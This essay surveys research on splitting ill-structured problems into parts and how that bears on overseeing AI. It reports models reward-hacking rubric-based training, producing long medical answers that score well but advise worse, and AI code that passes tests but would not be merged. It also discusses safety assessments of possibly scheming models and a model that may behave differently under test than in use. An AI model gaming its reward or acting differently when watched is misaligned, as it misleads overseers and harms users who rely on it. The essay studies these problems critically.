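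Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues, in *Information hiding in product development* (2003), describe a similar pattern, which they call design churn, in which the number of open problems repeatedly falls and rises again. They quote a manager at a car company who said, "We just churn and chase our tails". Their basic equation is *L*(*k*) = *W* *L*(*k* − 1), where *L*(*k*) lists the unfinished work in each task after *k* rounds. The matrix *W* describes how much of its own work each task completes in a round and how much rework it creates for the others.

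Suppose every team finishes all its work in each round but creates rework equal to 5% of that work for every other team. With ten teams, the total work shrinks to 45% of its previous size each round, because each team receives rework from nine others. With 21 teams it stays the same, and with 41 it doubles. The limit is almost the same as in the reopening model, but the backlog can now grow without end because all the teams create rework at once.

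Yassine and colleagues then add a delay. Local teams regularly report their progress to a team that integrates the whole system, but this team sends back its findings only at intervals, so the local teams work with old information in between. When the number of open problems falls, a manager therefore cannot tell whether the project is nearly finished or another batch of rework is about to arrive.

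The model produced churn even though it excluded changes in customer requirements and unreliable tests, which can also cause churn. So repeatedly returning to finished work is not by itself evidence that a project's problem is wicked, and more frequent feedback may be all the project needs.

*Complex Design Networks* (2018) simulates work on the task network of a real pharmaceutical development project, which has 582 tasks and 4,213 links, or about seven links per task. In the simulation, teams resolve open problems at one rate, and unresolved neighbours cause finished tasks to reopen at another. A finished task therefore becomes less likely to reopen as more of its neighbours close, whereas in the illustrative model it becomes more likely to. Having few neighbours also helps, but some problems can still stay open indefinitely, so the project may never finish.

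### The cost of cutting in the wrong places

Ethiraj and Levinthal tested what happens when designers choose the wrong number of parts. Their simulated system has thirty decisions, each with two options. The decisions form five groups of six. Decisions in the same group interact strongly, and decisions in some different groups interact weakly. The value of each decision is a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on the chosen option and on the decisions it interacts with. The system's performance is the average of the thirty values, so a random design scores about 0.5.

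The simulated designers do not know the five groups. They divide the thirty decisions into equal modules. In each round, every module changes one randomly chosen decision and keeps the change if its own score improves, regardless of the effect on the other modules.

Performance reached 0.680 after 100 rounds with the correct five modules. With thirty modules of one decision each, it stopped improving after about the tenth round and then cycled between 0.565 and 0.575, achieving only about two-fifths of the possible improvement. Changes that raised one module's score kept lowering its neighbours' scores, which led to further changes in those modules.

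Dividing the problem too little did much less harm than dividing it too much, because it mainly slowed the search rather than permanently reducing the quality of the result. A single module containing all thirty decisions could try only one change per round, but it still reached 0.663 after 100 rounds and about 0.685 after 1,000. Small errors in the number of modules made little difference, since three or six did about as well as five.

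Ethiraj and Levinthal also allowed designers to copy whole modules from competitors. Performance then reached 0.718 with the correct division, and between 0.69 and 0.71 with one, three, six or ten modules. With fifteen or thirty modules, it barely rose above its starting value, because copying and local changes kept undoing each other. Dividing too finely was better than dividing too coarsely only if the designers copied modules and made no changes of their own. Ethiraj and Levinthal consider that situation hard to find in practice, and advise designers who are unsure to choose larger modules.

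The simulation makes the pessimistic assumption that nobody tests a change against the whole system before accepting it. A project manager who did so could reject the harmful changes and stop the cycling. But this requires someone who can evaluate the whole system, and decomposition is supposed to make that unnecessary when people use it to oversee AI.

The system's performance is also defined the same way throughout, and a computer can calculate it for any design. The designers face a tame problem whose interactions they don't know. In a real project where the goals also changed, designers would have a second reason to reopen subproblems.

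### Ten minutes per programmer

Reopening a finished part is useful if it contains a mistake, but in Ought's Relay experiment, a mistake could stay in the work long after someone should have corrected it.

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. A typical problem is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first programmer had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code. The next programmer, who was new to the problem, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody found the answer.

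The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. One of the four, "Prize Strings", took only three players. On one of the unsolved problems, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was wrong by about one part in a hundred million, which still counted as a failure. The longest chain involved 41 people, or nearly seven hours of work if they all used their ten minutes. They made substantial progress but never fixed a line of code that set the first digit of a number incorrectly, because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find the error.

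Project Euler's problems are tame. Each has one correct answer, which the website checks automatically, and no player could discover halfway through that the question should be different. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. The relay failed mostly because each new player lacked the context that earlier players had built up, not because the problems were wicked.

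One participant recalled opening documents of about ten pages and needing the whole ten-minute turn to read the problem and the earlier attempts. Things went better when the previous player had left a clear, self-contained subproblem to do next, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some groups spent whole turns tidying up the notes, which suggests that part of the work was producing such subproblems.

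The experiment is weak evidence against factored cognition in general. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, but they spread the time very unevenly, and only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people. Most players had little practice dividing problems this way. Ought did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and the relay did not use a tree of separate subquestions, as factored cognition is meant to. Ought tried using such a tree the following year with software called Mosaic.

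### A million moves without an error

Language models can succeed with extremely short turns if each turn comes with all the context it needs. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *D* disks takes at least 2^*D* − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for twenty disks.

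In earlier experiments, leading models that wrote out the whole solution at once usually failed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues instead gave each move to a new copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned its move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next copy.

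To prevent errors from accumulating, the system asked several copies for the same move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a model gets a move right with probability *q*, and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins a vote with a required lead of *k* with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^*k*).

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle without voting. With a required lead of three, the chance of a mistake falls to about one in a billion per move, so the system would almost certainly solve the whole puzzle correctly. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but the model repeatedly made mistakes in some positions, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such shared errors, the system discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since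 both often indicated confused reasoning. The final solution contained no errors.

In this case, finer division was always better. If each copy had to make 100 moves at 99% accuracy, it would get them all right only 37% of the time, and the system would need many more samples to find matching correct answers. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of running the system grows exponentially with the number of moves per copy. With one move per copy, it grows only slightly faster than the length of the puzzle.

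The result is the reverse of Ethiraj and Levinthal's because a correct move never reopens an earlier one, which makes *p* zero in the reopening model. Each move still depends on the last, since it starts from the position the last one produced. But a short list of disks contains everything the next copy needs to know about the earlier moves, and the relay programmers had no equivalent of that list.

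Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and divided the task themselves. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which includes finding a plan. They tried a more general version on the multiplication of large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to divide the task, and others voted on the proposals. Early results were promising, but multiplication, like the puzzle, is a tame problem. They leave open whether there are important problems for which nobody can find such a division.

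Voting is also difficult to use for ill-structured tasks. It works only if the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one, and the system in the main experiment counted votes together only when the answers matched exactly. Two good plans for a waiting list would hardly ever match word for word. Even if another model judged which plans were similar enough, a majority could show only what the models tend to propose, which the clinic's patients might still dislike.

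### When several agents help

Most systems of AI agents give each agent a larger job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of task, model and organisation. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and another component simply put their outputs together. In the other three, the agents discussed their work with each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget, so a team could not outperform a single agent merely by doing more work.

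The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Effect of using a team, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workplace tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
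| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. This raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between them used up computing budget that the agents needed for planning. These losses came mainly from needlessly dividing a small, tame task, so they are poor evidence that its subproblems changed.

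Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the task's sequential nature, but the Towers of Hanoi is also strictly sequential. Meyerson's system worked on one move at a time and passed on the complete position after each. It also used several model calls per move, whereas Kim's teams shared a fixed budget. Sequential work can therefore suit decomposition if each agent waits its turn and the handover is short and complete.

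The study also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The table contains exceptions in both directions. Teams whose agents discussed their work did slightly better than a single agent on the workplace tasks, where the single agent already succeeded on well over 45%. On the command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded on less than 45%, yet teams with a coordinator did 19% worse than the single agent.

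Independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. The researchers estimated these figures from the extra text that agents produced when coordination failed, so they are better read as measures of wasted effort than of additional mistakes. Measured by the number of failed tasks, the increase was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for the teams' other features.

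A more basic limitation is that the study had no separate measure of how well each task decomposes. Its complexity scores for financial analysis (0.407) and Minecraft (0.419) were almost the same, although teams helped greatly in the first and did badly in the second. The researchers gave a plausible explanation for the difference after examining what the agents had done, but someone with a new task would have to judge beforehand whether its parts are independent.

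All six benchmarks also have a fixed goal and a way of scoring the answer, so an agent that discovers a better goal gets no credit for it. The study can therefore show the overhead of coordination and the harm from overlooked interactions, but not how teams cope when a partial result changes the assignment. The strongest models it tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the leading models of late 2026. Better models may divide work more sensibly, but a team of them also has less room to improve on a single agent.

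Building web applications is closer to ordinary design work, because the pieces of an application have to fit together in many ways. In the experiments in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the number of tokens (small units of text) used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose in larger teams. The total grew throughout. Use per agent may have risen because the number of pairs that might need to coordinate grows much faster than the team, from 28 pairs among eight agents to 120 among sixteen. But token counts do not show whether an agent was explaining its work to another agent or redoing work it had already finished.

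## Combining partial answers without a final test or a stopping rule

Even when people have finished every part of a project and don't need to reopen any, somebody still has to combine the parts, evaluate the result and decide whether to stop or try again. For the invoice, this took one addition and one check. In open-ended work, evaluating the result and deciding whether to stop can require more judgement than the parts did.

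### When to stop looking

Rittel and Webber held that planners working on wicked problems stop for reasons outside the problem, such as running out of money. Decision theory offers a precise stopping rule, but it requires a scale for measuring how good a solution is and the distribution of quality among the solutions still to come.

Suppose a designer makes one sketch after another. The quality of each is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, each sketch costs 0.02 on the same scale, and the designer can always go back to the best one so far. If the best sketch has quality *r*, another one helps only if its quality *x* is higher, and the gain is then *x* − *r*. Averaged over all possible values of *x*, the expected gain is

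∫ (*x* − *r*) d*x* from *r* to 1 = (1 − *r*)² / 2.

Another sketch is worth making as long as this expected gain exceeds 0.02. The two are equal when (1 − *r*)² = 0.04, which gives *r* = 0.8, so the designer should accept the first sketch that reaches 0.8. One sketch in five is that good, so the search takes five sketches on average and costs 0.1. The accepted sketch has an average quality of 0.9.

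If better software cuts the cost of a sketch to 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.9, although the design problem has not changed. Under the rule, a designer stops when another sketch would cost more than the improvement it is expected to bring, whether or not the problem is solved. Rittel and Webber would rightly call this an external reason for stopping.

People also stop working on many tame problems when further improvement isn't worth the time. A delivery company that wants the shortest route through 200 addresses can compare any two routes instantly, but it cannot try them all. It stops the search when a slightly shorter route would no longer be worth the wait. Stopping for this reason therefore does not make a problem wicked.

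Unlike a city planner, the delivery company has both inputs. It can measure routes in kilometres, a scale that everyone accepts. A planner's freeway route might score 0.9 with commuters and 0.2 with the residents whose homes lie in its path, so whether the planner stops looking for a better route depends on whose scale the planner uses.

The distribution matters just as much. If the designer's sketches can never exceed 0.7, a designer who waits for one that reaches 0.8 will never stop. If their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the right threshold is about 1.72, and a designer who accepts 0.8 stops far too early. Someone who makes many similar attempts can estimate the distribution from them. This is more difficult if each attempt is hard to undo, or if a new idea leads to solutions of a different kind. For example, the clinic manager could have tested fifty wordings of the reminder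 text without learning how well phone calls would work.

Dividing the work makes it even harder to know when to stop. Suppose twenty people each follow the designer's rule and deliver a part with an average quality of 0.9. If the quality of the whole is the average of its parts, it is also 0.9. But if 0.9 is the chance that each part works, and the whole fails when any part fails, the chance that the whole works is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A person who sees only one part cannot tell which case applies or how good that part needs to be.

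### Judgement that remains after the split

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which most of the risk comes from combining the partial answers. Under the plan it discusses, AI agents would do a growing share of the research on whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. This research would produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new system is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective ("scheming"). The paper argues that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

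Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but this alone does little harm. Nearly everyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even though hardly anyone could write down an exact rule for deciding. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much if they all tend to make the same mistake.

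Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity eventually forced physicists to abandon it. Physicists could correct the error because they could keep testing. There may be no such opportunity to correct a safety assessment, because the first sign of a mistake could be the behaviour of a dangerous system already in use.

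Splitting the assessment into pieces that people can judge more easily will still leave some fuzzy pieces. For example, somebody has to decide how much an experiment on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about the new system. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake would undermine every assessment that relies on the experiment. Debate, recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification all assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly.

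AI training may also make the remaining errors harder to find. If developers reward agents for research that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be those reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

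### Ten studies with one assumption

People can combine the pieces wrongly even if every piece is correct. Suppose, for example, that a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and ten studies all report that it is safe. Each study would always report a safe system as safe, but would also report an unsafe one as safe half the time.

If the studies are independent, an unsafe system gets ten favourable reports with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Given those reports, the probability that the system is unsafe is (1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024), or about 0.1%.

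Now suppose all ten studies assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, every study reports "safe" whether or not the system is safe. Overall, an unsafe system gets ten favourable reports with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024), or about 0.101. Given ten favourable reports, the probability that the system is unsafe is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%.

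| Number of studies, all reporting "safe" | Chance that the system is unsafe, if the studies are independent | Chance that it is unsafe, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

The assumption hardly matters with a single study, but with twenty, someone who ignores it underestimates the danger by a factor of almost 100,000. More studies of the same kind can never bring the figure below 9.1%. But if someone examines the assumption and reduces the chance that it is false to 1%, the original ten studies bring the figure down to about 1.1%.

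Ten reviewers could each read one study, find nothing wrong and approve it. Somebody has to compare the studies to notice the assumption they share, and ten verdicts of "safe" don't include enough information for that comparison.

Looking for shared assumptions could itself be a subproblem. One person could list each study's assumptions, and another could look for repeats. This would catch two studies that use the same technique for examining a model's internals. Bowkis and colleagues expect other connections to stay hidden, because the AI agents share training data, the reviewers share biases and the whole field shares concepts. Comparing studies in pairs may also miss connections that only appear among three or more. For example, if two coins are tossed, knowing how one landed doesn't help predict how the other landed or whether they match, but any two of these facts determine the third.

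People could also base the assessment on a few key studies, which have fewer connections to track, but they would then have to trust whoever chose the studies. Bowkis and colleagues propose instead that an agent periodically produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of work has found. The agent would score well if another agent could predict the original conclusions from these new studies alone. That would make the evidence easier to read, but if the original conclusions all rest on a false assumption, new studies that predict them perfectly may well preserve that assumption.

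The paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often such errors occur. The problem also arises outside AI, since forecasters and safety engineers combine evidence from related sources too. Some engineers draw networks of probabilities to track dependencies, but these networks can handle only the dependencies someone has thought to include.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming is a good field for studying final tests, because automatic tests can check a piece of code and an experienced programmer can judge the same code as a whole. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared the two kinds of assessment.

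In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, and none was good enough for the project to accept as it stood. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core of the task wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix one of these four, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original programmers to do a task from scratch.

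In the review METR calls "holistic", reviewers looked for five specific kinds of failure and accepted a submission only if it had none. The study therefore compares automatic tests with a longer checklist more than with an overall judgement.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closer to the second comparison. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, without knowing which were which. The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the review. METR treated that figure as the best achievable score, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

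This is good evidence that passing the tests overstates how useful the code is. But the maintainers' verdicts are an unreliable standard too, since they rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had accepted. The AI agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's much stronger models may do better.

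Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, were so specific that they could reject correct fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and released a cleaned-up set, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. It later found serious flaws in that set too and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, while others checked so little that incomplete work could pass.

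OpenAI traces many of these flaws to the origin of the tasks. The tasks come from projects where people worked out the requirements in long discussions, and someone then wrote tests for the change they had agreed on. Such a test can be useful to those people even if it doesn't define what every good solution must do. So even in programming, a final test can depend on judgements that aren't available to the person or program running it.

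Programmers seem to be aware of this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed them about changes that had passed all automatic checks. For every type of change, respondents who were less willing to accept an AI-written version than a human-written one without further explanation outnumbered those who were more willing. The gap was widest for refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, with 146 respondents rating the AI-written version lower and 21 rating it higher. Tests can show that a program still does the same thing, but not that it has become easier to understand, which is usually why people refactor. However, both versions had passed the same checks, so the gap may partly reflect a general distrust of AI.

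The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) placed more importance on independent reasoning than on tests or explanations when deciding whether to approve AI-written code. Both surveys record what programmers say about reviewing code, which may differ from what they do when many changes are waiting for review.

### Replacing an overall judgement with a checklist

There is usually no automatic test for medical advice or legal writing, so developers often decompose the evaluation itself into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. An AI judge checks an answer against each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward in training.

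The case for judging each criterion separately is that an overall verdict reveals little about its causes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that a learner that sees only which of two answers won cannot tell which criterion decided it. A strength on one criterion may have hidden a weakness on another. Separate verdicts remove this ambiguity, and people can inspect them later.

Turning the separate verdicts back into one number is the weak point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. Training raised the model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on other criteria, which physicians had written and the training did not use, for whether an answer makes the right decision for the person asking.

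When points are summed, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a difficult one. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about emergency care, and the model can produce it far more reliably. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

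The researchers then kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the reward combined them:

| Reward used in training | Rubric score | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

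Scoring the whole list at once recovered almost 40% of the loss. The criteria stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the rule for combining matters. Halving the maximum answer length recovered almost none of the loss, so length alone does not explain the damage. Every trained version in the table still did much worse on the physicians' criteria than the untrained model. The effect depends on the subject. With the same kind of weighted sum, a comparable score for appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science but rose by 16.0 points in writing, and the researchers could not explain the improvement. An AI model applied the physicians' criteria, so the scores don't show what the physicians would have thought of the answers.

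Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute more of the problem to what rubrics leave out. They had three leading AI models compare medical answers from before and after training. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something. Rubric writers can fairly easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead.

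The two explanations are compatible. Changing the combining rule recovered only part of the loss, so missing criteria may also have contributed. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) address both problems in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They found that some parts of the score fell systematically while the total rose. Their remedy compares answers with each other separately on each dimension of quality. It also uses overall preferences, which the rubric was supposed to replace, to work out which dimensions the rubric lacks.

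These studies mostly rely on AI judges, but for *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks and was told to make them excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers scored some of the documents against a rubric written by legal experts. On other tasks, they chose the better of two documents. Their choices matched the intended order 67% of the time, compared with 54% for the rubric scores and 50% for guessing. When the researchers pooled the judgements on each task, the average correlation with the intended ranking was 0.908 for the choices and 0.150 for the rubric scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

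The lawyers' choices may partly reflect document length. In a follow-up that reversed which document was longer, the researchers estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers would be right about 56% of the time, little better than the rubrics. This correction may be too large, because careful legal work often needs more space. The "correct" order also came from the instructions to Claude, so the experiment shows which method better recovers those instructions, and only indirectly which better recognises good legal work.

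Splitting a judgement into separate criteria does not reliably bring people and AI raters into closer agreement. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared overall ratings with ratings on separate criteria, both for student essays and for answers to instructions. They had expected separate criteria to help, but simpler prompts did not guarantee closer agreement. Representative examples and additional context helped more. Strict rules for combining the criteria, such as counting one essay as better only if it did at least as well on every criterion, tended to reduce agreement.

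A checklist is therefore more useful for finding what is wrong with a piece of work than for deciding whether it is good. Someone who also judges the work as a whole can treat a disagreement between the two methods as a reason to look again. For example, a medical answer that gets a high rubric score but that a doctor dislikes probably deserves a second reading.

### Are the parts easier to judge than the whole?

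Supporters of decomposition can reply that people only have to find each subtask easier to judge correctly than the whole task. Bowkis and colleagues agree that decomposition remains useful under this condition, but say it is an open question how far the condition holds for the research they discuss.

The condition is reasonable but incomplete, because small errors add up and some faults do not lie in any one part. Suppose a reviewer who reads a whole report judges it correctly 70% of the time, whether it is sound or faulty. Ten other reviewers each check one part, judge it correctly 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A manager accepts the report only if all ten parts pass:

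| Condition of the report | Chance of rejection after reading the whole | Chance of rejection after checking the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 40% |
| One part contains a mistake | 70% | 97% |
| Each part is right, but they don't fit together | 70% | 40% |

Checking the parts is much better at catching a mistake inside one of them, but it also rejects more sound reports. If the parts don't fit together, the report is exactly as likely to be rejected as a sound one, so the verdict gives no information about that fault. The shared assumption behind the ten safety studies is a fault of this kind, so raising each reviewer's accuracy from 95% to 99% would reduce false alarms but would not help to find it.

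An experiment could measure this by giving reviewers a mix of sound reports and reports with known faults, some within a single part and some between parts. One group would review whole reports and another would review the parts separately, with the same total time for each group. Some of the people combining the verdicts on the parts would be given the correct verdict on every part. If they still reach the wrong conclusion about the whole report, the error comes from the combining step.

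Such an experiment needs tasks that are hard for the reviewers but whose answers the researchers know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that only experts can judge, as well as finished research too recent to be in a model's training data. They also propose that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. To study the combining step more directly, researchers could test how well agents predict sets of related events.

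Good results would be encouraging for difficult tasks on which experts eventually agree. They would be much weaker evidence about the freeway, because the researchers would first have to decide whether to score the reviewers' verdicts against the commuters' answer or the residents'.

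## Dividing the problem during the work instead of beforehand

The clinic manager divided the problem into three parts before anyone had sent a reminder, and the patients' replies then showed that the division was wrong. A supporter of decomposition can answer that the manager's only mistake was choosing all the parts at the start. In adaptive decomposition, a solver chooses each subproblem after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. If this works, ill structure only prevents solvers from dividing a problem in advance.

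### One subproblem at a time

Adaptive decomposition repeats a short cycle:

1. Write down the problem as it looks now, including what would count as success.
2. Pose one subproblem whose answer would help.
3. Read the answer, including anything in it that nobody asked for.
4. Revise the problem statement, and mark any earlier answers that no longer fit it.
5. Stop, or return to step 2.

The clinic's manager could have started with "patients forget their appointments, so remind them" and gone on like this:

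| Subproblem | Answer | Revised problem statement |
|---|---|---|
| Text the patients for 40 appointments by hand the day before. What happens? | Two reply that evening that they aren't coming, and their slots go unused | Keep the doctors' time filled |
| How much notice does the receptionist need to fill a slot? | Two days, with a list of people who want to come sooner | Remind patients three days ahead and keep a waiting list |
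| Try this with another 40 appointments. How many cancelled slots get filled? | Two patients cancel, and the receptionist fills both slots | Write the sending program and set up the list |

The manager orders the program only after the third answer, so nobody has to rewrite it. This takes longer, because each trial must finish before the next one starts, whereas three people could work on the original three parts at once.

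The method also largely meets Rittel and Webber's objection that a planner would have to know every conceivable solution in advance. Suppose each question has three possible answers, and each answer calls for a different next question. A plan six questions deep that covers every case must contain 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 questions, while a solver who waits for each answer before choosing the next question asks only six. But waiting doesn't provide a test of the result or make the judges agree, and it helps only if somebody notices in step 4 that the problem has changed.

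Factored cognition allows a problem to be divided during the work. In amplification, a person asks the model subquestions one at a time and can read the first answer before writing the next subquestion. Each copy in HCH can divide the question it receives in the same way, so neither scheme requires a complete plan at the start.

### When a worker thinks the question is wrong

The difficulty is that each copy can revise only its own part of the problem. Simon's architect kept a single, changing representation of the house, and so knew about the heating when choosing a cheaper sheathing. In HCH, one copy may choose the sheathing while another designs the heating, and neither sees the other's work. Their common parent sees only the short answers they return.

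A person can sit quietly in a meeting for half an hour and then speak up when they hear a proposal for something they tried last week. A worker can't do this after it has returned its answer and gone. The parent and the worker are copies with a shared long-term memory, so the parent knows everything the worker knew beforehand. But the parent needs a cue to recognize a connection to what it knows, and the cue may be a detail the worker left out because it seemed irrelevant to the question.

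Suppose a worker has to cut a reminder to 160 characters and sees that patients can't reply to the number it comes from. This may be a mistake, or the clinic may have turned off replies deliberately. The worker can't tell, and neither can the parent, whose task was only to word the message. The decision about replies lies two levels further up. A useful objection has to reach that level and make sense to someone who has never seen the draft.

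False alarms make this harder. The first two layers in Ought's thought experiment contain 10,100 workers. If one in a hundred objects to a good question, there will be 101 mistaken objections. At three minutes each, the person at the top, who has only fifteen minutes, would need about five hours to consider them all. The first layer therefore has to filter the objections, although its members don't know the whole problem either. If each person passes on a sound objection 80% of the time, a sound objection that must go through five people reaches the top about a third of the time.

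### Three repairs and what they cost the checker

The easiest fix is to let workers return an objection alongside the answer, such as "this assumes that patients can't reply". This is probably worth doing in any case, but a checker who can compare an answer with its question still needs some knowledge of the larger problem to judge an objection. Training may also teach an AI model to object too often, because objecting is easier than answering, or too rarely, because reviewers dislike objections. Developers could measure this by mixing questions with known faults among sound ones and counting how many of each the model objects to.

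Shared notes would help workers keep track of changes elsewhere in the project, so the copy designing the heating could read that another copy had changed the sheathing. However, its answer would then depend on what the notes contained at that moment, and a checker would need the same version. A wrong entry could also mislead every later worker, and their agreement would no longer be independent evidence. Reading the notes would take time too. Programmers in Ought's relay used up their ten minutes reading ten pages of notes.

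Developers can also give each worker more context. Suppose a project has a hundred one-page pieces, each checked by a different worker. Without any context, the workers read 100 pages in total. With nine pages of context for each piece, they read 1,000, and if each piece needs all the others, they read 10,000. In that last case, every worker reads the whole project, so dividing it has saved no effort.

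Better AI models will ease this problem more for the workers than for the people checking them. A model can read a long document in seconds, but its human overseer reads no faster than before. The overseer still has little to read if finding an answer requires context but checking it doesn't. For example, a programmer may have to read most of a program to find a bug, while a reviewer can confirm it by running a single test. A choice of problem statement is rarely this easy to check, because the reviewer would have to know the alternatives.

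### Wentworth, Wei Dai and the infinite bureaucracy

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the whole approach in a deliberately one-sided polemic, calling HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He accepted that some work divides well, such as production-line work. But he argued that developers who rely on decomposition as their main way of making AI safe must also divide every subproblem, and then the subproblems of those. In his view, one subproblem that people can't divide without missing something crucial is enough to ruin the plan. He thought that anyone who had worked in a company with more than a dozen people would know how common such subproblems are.

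Wentworth's best example is a contract. A business owner knows what the contract should achieve but not much law, and the lawyer is in the opposite position. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a much better one than the two of them together. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and he sees no good general solution. The example suits the oversight of AI, where a person knows what they want and the model has the expertise to do it. But his claim about contracts is a prediction from experience, since he didn't compare any.

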